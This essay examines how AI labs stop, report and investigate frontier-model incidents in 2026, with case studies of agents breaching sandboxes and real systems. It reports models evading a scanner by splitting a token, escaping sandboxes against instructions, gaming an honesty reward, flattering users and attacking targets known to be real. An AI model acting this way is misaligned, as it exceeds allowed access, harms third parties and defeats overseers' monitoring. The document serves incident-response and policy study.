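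OpenAI used most of these options in July 2026. The network block was among the fastest. On July 20, OpenAI cut outbound network access for every workload in the affected research environment, three days before staff reported that the attacking model's family had been shut down. Cutting the network probably made the slower steps less risky. To lock the weights, staff moved the saved copies to restricted storage, removed them from where researchers had kept them and began replacing the encryption keys. Unlike deletion, this kept the model available for a later investigation.

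The stopping formula from the previous section also helps a lab decide how far to extend a stop, if the lab applies it to each extension separately. Suppose the engineer has ended the suspicious run, and there is a 10% chance that another run in the same environment has found the same gap and will do $200 million of harm. Pausing those runs overnight costs $2 million and avoids $20 million of harm on average, so she should pause them. Halting all the company's other training costs $50 million and has only a 1% chance of preventing harm on the same scale. It would avoid $2 million of harm on average, so on these figures the lab should leave the other training running.

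These probabilities are least certain in the first hour, when a stop has also caused the least disruption. It therefore often makes sense to start with a broad stop for an hour or two, then resume whatever staff can show is unaffected.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the warning signs the company overrode before release.

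Some of the expert testers who try each new OpenAI model by hand said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on those results and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

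The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a model trained to please people will tend to do well when a company tests whether people like it. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's messages. This reduced much of the harm without changing the model. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

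Rolling back the update also meant giving up its intended improvements, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Users lost little, since they had been using the old version a few days earlier. They would have lost even less if OpenAI had delayed the release by a week to look into the testers' unease. OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user tests look good.

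### Going back three days in training

During training, a lab regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer. They returned to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared and discarded three days of reinforcement learning.

Anthropic reports that the model also kept piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. The habit of writing the notes came from training tasks that mentioned a reviewer, and the model had carried it over to tasks that didn't. Anthropic therefore changed the training environments as well as going back, since the same tasks could have taught the model the habit again. Changing the environments alone would have left the habit in the weights.

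This stop caused little disruption because staff noticed the problem early and no customer was using the model. Anthropic had detected a tendency to cheat in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, only late in training. Returning to a clean checkpoint at that stage would presumably have meant discarding far more work.

A rollback removes only what the model learned after the checkpoint, and staff can check that checkpoint only for behaviour they already know about. Some behaviour also builds up gradually, so there may be no obvious checkpoint to return to. OpenAI found that complex cheating and severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

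### The pause of OpenAI's long-task model

OpenAI also paused internal access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. A limited number of staff had been using the model under monitoring, and it had disproved Erdős's well-known unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the incidents that led to the pause.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

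In the other case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its code because it contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program rejoin them when it ran. It wrote openly that this was to get past the scanner. Checking each action separately could easily miss this, because neither piece looks like a token.

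OpenAI made four changes before it restored limited access:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which it had been worse at.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. On July 20, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

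The replay was a sensible test, but OpenAI gives no figures for it, and the model may not have tried the same thing the second time. Some of the missed cases also sound more serious than "low severity". In one, the model logged into its user's other machines without good reason, and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. The first would be at least a Level 2 incident in the example severity table, and the second was arguably a near miss.

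When the monitor pauses a session, the user can examine it and decide whether to resume. This means false alarms cause little disruption, but the user is waiting for the result and may resume too readily. Requiring a second person's agreement would be safer in serious cases.

The pause was also narrow. It covered employees' use of one model, and OpenAI applied the resulting safeguards to that kind of use. The safeguards were not running during the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI had apparently restored access to the long-task model by then. In its first disclosure of the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it had left them off intentionally to test the models' hacking ability. The company had already seen that a persistent model would look for ways out of a sandbox, so before closing the case it could have asked which other activities depended on sandboxes.

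### Keeping evidence while removing the danger

Stopping a run can destroy the information needed to explain it. Shutting down a virtual machine may erase its memory, and rebuilding a service may erase files the model left there. But copying everything first gives the model more time to act.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes spending the first six hours preserving evidence, before anyone settles on an explanation. Staff would secure the logs, record the versions of the model and the test, and save the full sequence of prompts and outputs. They would also pause access to the model where possible and keep their observations separate from their interpretations. Xiyue offers this as an early proposal for criticism. Its main strength is the last step, because writing "the model contacted an outside server" leaves more possible causes open than writing "the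 sandbox was misconfigured".

Six hours is too long to leave a dangerous model running, so the engineer at 2.10 could first cut the sandbox's network connection, then freeze the virtual computer and copy its memory and disk, and only then end the run. If the network block fails, she should end the run at once and accept the loss. A lab can reduce that loss by continuously sending logs to a separate store that the model can't reach.

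O'Brien and colleagues point out that computer-security teams sometimes leave intruders alone for a while to find out who they are and what they want. That reason for waiting is much weaker when the intruder is the lab's own model, because the lab has already identified it and can try to reproduce the behaviour later in a better sandbox.

OpenAI's responders preserved evidence on July 5 by keeping the package service's storage when they took the service offline. The agents' messages may well have survived there after the rebuild cleared them from the live service. But saved evidence can improve a decision to restart only if someone reads it first.

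OpenAI did better on July 20, after agents had left files in a stranger's account on another company's storage service, where anyone could read them. Staff arranged to save copies and remove the originals. Deleting the files without copying them might have lost the credentials that linked the attack to Hugging Face.

### Narrow stops and broad ones

A narrow stop suits a fault that staff understand, but OpenAI's staff did not understand theirs in early July. A broad stop can work even when staff don't fully understand the cause, but it can also halt the work that would uncover it.

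After finding that Claude had broken into outside organisations, Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Such tests are risky, but they are also how a lab learns how dangerous a model is. Anthropic resumed them with new safeguards. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some of the riskiest environments stayed off pending manual review. Sorting work by risk is probably better than treating all of it alike, as long as the lab can tell which work is risky.

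Restrictions on customers can also hinder safety work. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse its records of the attack. The models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted security teams. A lab could approve such exceptions in advance, since an organisation under attack has little time to apply for one.

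### Customers and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Stopping a model gets harder as more people depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. Suddenly withdrawing a model that hospitals or emergency services use could itself cause harm. These customers need a tested fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person, and the lab should contact them first.

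The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows why a lab also has to prepare for narrow stops. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected security partners that had fewer safeguards. The US government's order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model.

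The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, even though the order didn't require it to cut off Americans. Its other models remained available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. Such controls would make a narrower stop possible but would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

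Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. The company had an interest in saying so, although it named the models it had tested.

The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so customers lose some capability but can keep working. A lab that has such a fallback ready can restrict a model sooner and with less argument.

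### Why released weights can't be recalled

All the stops that affect customers depend on the lab running the model on computers it controls. When someone sends a request to Fable 5, Anthropic can refuse it, filter it or send it to another model. Someone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights can run the model without contacting the developer, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can ask hosting companies to remove copies and, if it released the weights itself, take down the download page and publish a safer version. But it can't switch off a copy on a private machine or make the machine's owner install the safer version.

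OpenAI's long-task model caused a much smaller version of this problem when it posted its contest results on GitHub. Staff closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited the method, including one produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was a harmless way to train a small model faster, but a lab that publishes weights has to assume when testing that any dangerous ability it misses will stay available.

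## Reporting to governments, affected parties and the public

If the model in the 2.10 a.m. case logged in to a stranger's server with a stolen password, ending the run does not disable the password. The server's owner needs to change it but may not know that anyone has used it. Governments have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents, but only to officials, so the owner may not be told.

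### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but following it is one way to meet a binding duty in the AI Act to report serious incidents "without undue delay". That duty began on August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could enforce it only from August 2, 2026.

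The deadlines below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the European Commission's code. The EU fines come from the AI Act itself.

| Rules | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
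| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery | Same |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from deciding that one occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
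| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery | Same |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days from learning of the model's involvement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
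| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | Same | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | A death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Same | 15 days | Same |

The state fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the maximum first fine of $1 million is very little. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its past incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, so that fine would equal less than two days of this spending. By comparison, the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual sales.

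Both states keep the reports confidential. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so a company that finds an AI model in its servers can tell California even if the developer doesn't.

### One break-in under three sets of rules

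Suppose that in 2027 a large lab that has offices in both states and has signed the EU code is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. On March 1 the model gets onto a freight company's server through a connection the lab thought it had closed, and copies customer records. On March 8 a reviewer reading transcripts suspects that the server is real. Engineers confirm this on March 10, and the lab's lawyers finish their analysis on March 19.

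If the EU code applies, the lab has five days to report after learning that its model was involved. The report is due on March 15 if those days are counted from the engineers' confirmation. But the code also covers links that a developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood", so the AI Office could argue that the report is due on March 13.

California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and this break-in probably doesn't meet it because nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive the lab. Suppose the model also altered the test's logs to hide the connection, and the lab accepts that this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If the engineers found the altered logs on March 10 too, New York's deadline is March 13 and California's is March 25. The lab might claim that it hadn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers said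 so, which would move California's deadline to April 3. New York's reference to a reasonable belief seems intended to prevent that kind of delay.

None of these deadlines runs from March 1, when the break-in happened. California's statute sets a limit of 15 days from discovery, although a State Assembly analysis describes it as 15 days from the incident. A lab that takes months to read its transcripts can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadlines.

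The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and most kinds of these incidents require harm to have already happened. Read literally, the rule may not cover a model that has taken over a hospital's systems but hasn't yet hurt anyone.

The two state laws clearly cover models that a company uses only internally. Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers must also send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. But both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a smaller research model could fall outside them.

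The EU's position is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the reporting duty applies only once a developer has placed a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the main model behind the July attack. The AI Act supports this reading, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But signatories to the code promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. A signatory that failed to report a serious incident with an unreleased model would be breaking its promise, but the Commission might not be able to fine it.

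The freight company still doesn't know about the breach, because none of the three sets of rules requires the lab to tell it. Data-breach laws generally require whoever held the data to give notice, and the freight company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

### Three disclosures from 2026

On June 18, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI told the government on September 10, in an email to a publicly listed address. That was 84 days after the intrusion and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it. A 72-hour rule would have required the email by September 3 at the latest.

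The public learned of the intrusion in late September from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. OpenAI apologised within days (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

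Some of the delay was in Canberra, according to emails and texts reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An email to a general address is easy to overlook, and Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have used more of the proper channels.

Anthropic moved much faster once it started looking. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for unexpected internet access on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three intrusions. On July 27 it notified Irregular, the outside company whose test environment the models had been using, and began contacting the three victims. It published its findings on July 30.

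In the most serious intrusion, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its test, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from that scanner to go further into the company's systems. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

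Anthropic disclosed the intrusions quickly once it had found them, but it was slow to detect them, as the earliest dated from April. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), the security researcher Charlie Eriksen welcomes the review and the quick disclosure but is concerned that nobody seemed to be watching the tests in real time. Anthropic agrees that real-time monitoring would have helped.

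Publishing early also let Anthropic give its own interpretation first. It called the intrusions closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, and listed ways they differed from OpenAI's. That interpretation may be fair, since Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. But Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised its target was real, which faulty network settings alone would not explain. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR.

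In September, Google confirmed an event from May, apparently the hacking test in which Gemini broke into three companies. Those four months can't be compared fairly with the six days Anthropic took to publish, because Anthropic's count starts at discovery and we don't know when Google found out. A disclosure is much more useful if it says when the event happened, when the company discovered it, and when those affected heard about it.

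### How soon to tell people

Victims often can't find out about an intrusion unless the lab tells them. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare intrusion without OpenAI's email. Until victims know, they can't change stolen passwords or check what else the model touched. Many organisations keep server logs for only a few months, so their records of the intrusion may also expire before they find out.

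Early disclosure also lets competitors check their own systems. If OpenAI had waited until its technical report was ready on August 26, Anthropic might have kept running the same tests for another month.

One objection to early reporting is that early accounts contain mistakes. Anthropic had to correct its post four days later, though it changed only the name of an evaluation. A wrong warning could also make a company spend a day investigating needlessly, but that still seems less harmful than leaving a real intruder's access open. Both states already allow for early mistakes by letting developers amend a report, and the EU code lets them note what they don't yet know.

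Legal risk is a stronger objection to reporting. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and that 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. Australia is considering whether the Medicare intrusion broke its laws. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the lab can still be sued. A lab's lawyers will therefore tend to advise waiting, especially when the victim doesn't know about the incident. Legislators could change that advice by making the penalty for hiding an incident much larger than the likely cost of reporting it.

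A public report can also help attackers if it describes a flaw that nobody has fixed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Such records would let outsiders check a lab's account, but they could contain working attacks and details of the victims' systems. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly edited transcript within a week and held back the others to protect the organisations involved.

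Most of these drawbacks come from telling the public, so they are a weak reason to delay telling the victim. The lab in the freight example could contact the company on March 8, as soon as the reviewer became suspicious. The message would need to include only what the model seemed to have accessed, when, which passwords to change and whom to call. The lab could notify regulators within 72 hours. It could hold off on a public notice until the company had secured its server, but perhaps for no longer than two weeks, so that it couldn't use a slow repair as an excuse to say nothing.

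### Reports between companies

Confidential reports to a state do little to help other labs. An anonymized yearly total would arrive too late and contain too little detail for labs to check their own systems. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Even so, Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's public announcement.

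American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. A similar system could warn all AI labs about a faulty test environment within days. But it would be harder to hide which lab had made a report, because there are only a few frontier labs and each would recognise the others' incidents.

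Companies that supply tests should be part of any such system. If a supplier serves several labs, one open connection could affect all of them, and only the supplier knows who its clients are.

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. Kwon said the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and will notify those affected immediately in future. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering.

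### When one government should tell another

SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Foreign governments aren't on the list. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare intrusion in California, the law would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

Gomez and Machado propose a test with eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Officials first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the case falls under an exclusion, such as military use. They then report three kinds of event to other governments immediately, without waiting for anyone to confirm harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. For everything else, officials consider whether the event is part of a pattern,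 how severe it is, whether containing it requires help from abroad, and whether it has irreversible effects in other countries. The last criterion covers near misses that could recur elsewhere.

The possible results are to escalate, to alert other governments, or to do nothing. When Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. One of those three was an alleged ricin plot that they call a near miss, so the last criterion doesn't cover every case it might seem to.

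The Medicare intrusion would probably have led to at least an alert, because it did little known harm but exposed a weakness that could affect other governments. If officials had judged that OpenAI had lost control of the model, they would have escalated the incident immediately. That could be hard to judge, because a model that leaves its test environment for an hour and then finishes its task is out of control in one sense but not in others.

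Nuclear safety offers a precedent for reporting AI incidents to other countries. In April 1986, a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Later that year, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others without delay if a nuclear accident could affect them. An agreement on AI incidents would depend more heavily on the developer reporting them, because a government may see no sign that an AI model has broken into its website. Each country would also need to give labs a contact who can be reached at any hour.

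## Investigating the cause and deciding when to restart

When the owner of the overnight test arrives at eight and wants to restart it, the lab has to work out why the model made an outside connection and separately decide whether the test can safely run again. Staff may find the exact gap the model used and still have good reason to wait, because they don't know which other gaps the model might use. They may also be able to resume some work, such as tasks that need no tools, before they know the cause.

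### The post-incident review

A post-incident review is a written account of what went wrong, why, and what the organisation will change. Staff first build a timeline from logs and interviews. It should start well before the alert and record what each person knew at each point, so that reviewers don't judge anyone's decisions by information that emerged later.

Next they list the contributing causes. Incidents rarely have just one, and a team that looks for a single root cause tends to settle on one it knows how to fix. Suppose the model got out because a package server forwarded its request to the internet. It had tried to get out because its task was impossible, and nobody had told it which systems were off limits. Removing any of these causes might have prevented the incident.

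The reviewers then ask why each defence failed, and give every repair an owner and a deadline. For the invented test, the result might look like this:

| Defence | Why it failed | Action | Owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that tasks are solvable | Nobody repeated it after an update broke this task | Run a known solution before each test | Test owner, 5 days |
| Sandbox | Its package server forwarded requests it didn't recognise | Block outside traffic at the edge of the cluster | Head of infrastructure, before any restart |
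| Monitor | It ignored 40 failed attempts before the connection | Alert on repeated attempts | Monitoring lead, 2 weeks |
| Call list | The first number belonged to someone who had left | Test the list every month | Head of incident response, 1 day |

Anthropic reported in August on break-ins by Claude during testing. It found that it had largely relied on one defence, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. It now asks outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents often look for another way to finish a broken one. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). Claude had received a false claim of this kind, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

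Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. On July 30, it called the intrusions closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August 31, it was also naming two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model seemed to interpret signs that it was on the real internet in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. The other was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. A lab that planned its fixes from the first explanation might have corrected the network settings without changing the training.

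AI labs can also rerun an incident, which crash investigators can't do. Anthropic is using a method called resampling, in which a model repeats the situation while researchers change one feature of it. Suppose a model attacks a real target in 40 of 100 repeats, but in only 5 of 100 when researchers remove the false statement about internet access. That statement was then probably a contributing cause. The method is less reliable if the model can tell that it is in a rerun.

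### Blameless review and senior decisions

In a blameless review, people explain what they did without facing punishment for honest mistakes. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and many software companies now use it. An engineer who dismissed an alert may be the only person who knows why it looked harmless, and she is unlikely to explain if doing so could get her fired.

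A "just culture", an idea the psychologist James Reason set out in 1997, reserves punishment for recklessness and deliberate harm. Reason used a substitution test to help decide whether someone should be punished. If another person with the same training and information would probably have made the same mistake, punishing this person is unlikely to prevent it from happening again.

The main objection to blameless reviews is that they can protect senior people. A reviewer can write that "monitoring did not cover the evaluations" and leave out that somebody chose to run them anyway. Reviewers can find an engineer's actions in the logs, but an executive's decision to keep a release date may be in an email that they never ask to see. If OpenAI executives did reject employees' warnings about monitoring, as the New York Times reported, a review should establish what those executives knew and why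 they went ahead.

Reviewers in a blameless review can still name the decision and the role of whoever made it, and leave any discipline to a separate process. The lead reviewer can't report to someone whose decisions are under review. If the chief executive made those decisions, the reviewers need to report to the board or come from outside the lab.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models'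 raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the investigation's period as June 26 to July 13. Fortune reported a start date of July 7, and nearly all the transcripts are from that day or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The June 27 decision to let the test continue fell within the period, but the investigators were studying the agents' behaviour, not the staff's.

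The investigators could describe the scope and conditions of their work in general terms, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. In return, METR could state on the cover whether OpenAI had removed anything important without disclosing it in the text, and it said OpenAI had not. This makes it harder for a company to hide an important cut, although readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

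METR discloses other limits. The data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and there was so much data that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future affected some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who works by invitation has a reason to be careful about offending the company being investigated.

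A sceptic can add that OpenAI chose the dates and supplied the evidence. As a result, the public knows much more about why the agents attacked than about why people let them continue. Mowshowitz had found the same gap in OpenAI's own report. To its credit, OpenAI let the investigators in during its own inquiry and gave them more data when they said the first sets were incomplete.

Air-accident investigators have legal powers, so they don't depend on this kind of goodwill. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what its inquiry will cover, and it can enter a crash site, inspect records and compel witnesses to testify. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part because they know the aircraft, but they can't send lawyers or insurers, and the Board writes the analysis itself. Courts can't admit its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives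 companies less reason to hold back. The Board can't order repairs, but the Department of Transportation has to answer its recommendations within 90 days.

For a similar body for AI, the power to set its own scope and question staff would matter more than longer visits. It would also need formal responses to its recommendations, whereas METR's scope did not include OpenAI's plans for repairs.

### Evaluators who are already inside

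Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab continuously, so they don't need an invitation after each incident. In his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Eleven days later, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reported that there was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation.

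The labs had already tried something similar. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In October, METR and Redwood published findings from a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year, including several vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

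The pilots are good evidence that outsiders find problems, but they came before the September pledges, so they can't show that the labs have kept them. Mowshowitz's report that evaluators hadn't received everything the labs promised suggests only partial progress. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that by the end of November, Amodei wanted a law requiring such evaluators. The most useful addition would be the right for evaluators to check repairs before work resumes.

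### Five stops and restarts

The table compares the main stops of 2026, based on the companies' own statements. In each case, the company itself judged whether it had met the conditions.

| Stop | Conditions for restarting | What stayed stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to RL environments, April, about a month | Environments meet a common specification; staff re-certify every environment they fixed | Flagged environments (over 10% of those in use), until fixed | Some flawed environments still got through |
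| Anthropic pauses hacking evaluations and higher-risk RL after the July discoveries | Real-time monitoring; new practices for outside testers | Some high-risk RL environments, at the end of August | Anthropic's analysis of the causes continued |
| OpenAI pauses RL on its latest models intended for release, two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | Its largest RL run and many Astra workloads | A research model reached the internet in September |
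| OpenAI holds its largest RL run until August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place | Some smaller experimental runs | Same |
| OpenAI pauses frontier RL and internal use, September 20 to October 1 | Repairs to flaws that its own agents found; better monitoring and shutdown | Training with live internet access | OpenAI announced the restart on October 23 |

The April freeze had the clearest condition for restarting, because staff could apply it to one environment at a time. But Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags, which made the check less reliable. Anthropic imposed the freeze partly because of the backlog of unvetted environments and partly because it had found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

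That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, so the exit criteria didn't cover the activity in which Claude had broken out.

After the July discoveries, Anthropic also had to alter its new monitor before using it in RL. Penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach the model to avoid detection instead of to behave. Anthropic says it modified the monitor to avoid that incentive.

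OpenAI first stopped any frontier model in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then cleared these workloads one by one. The two-week RL pause was in addition to this, and OpenAI says it did not halt all research. On August 18, OpenAI said it wanted to use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run. It restarted that run ten days later.

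OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It also gives some evidence on alignment from simulated hacking tests that OpenAI based on the tasks from the July incident. In these tests, a model could cheat by attacking the systems around it. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

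This is a large improvement, but a result of zero doesn't mean the model never cheats. A model with a 1% chance of cheating on each test still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tests without cheating. OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran. In July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, and at a rate of 1%, about 300 out of 30,000 agents would try to cheat. Small trials can therefore show that a model has improved, but not that a large run is safe without a secure sandbox.

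OpenAI's sandbox failed again on September 20, 23 days after the large run restarted, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had said in August that it was designing its network controls so that a model could not get out by compromising a single workload or service, but a single configuration error let this one out. Detection had improved much more than containment. Monitoring caught this model within minutes, while the July intrusion had gone unnoticed for days.

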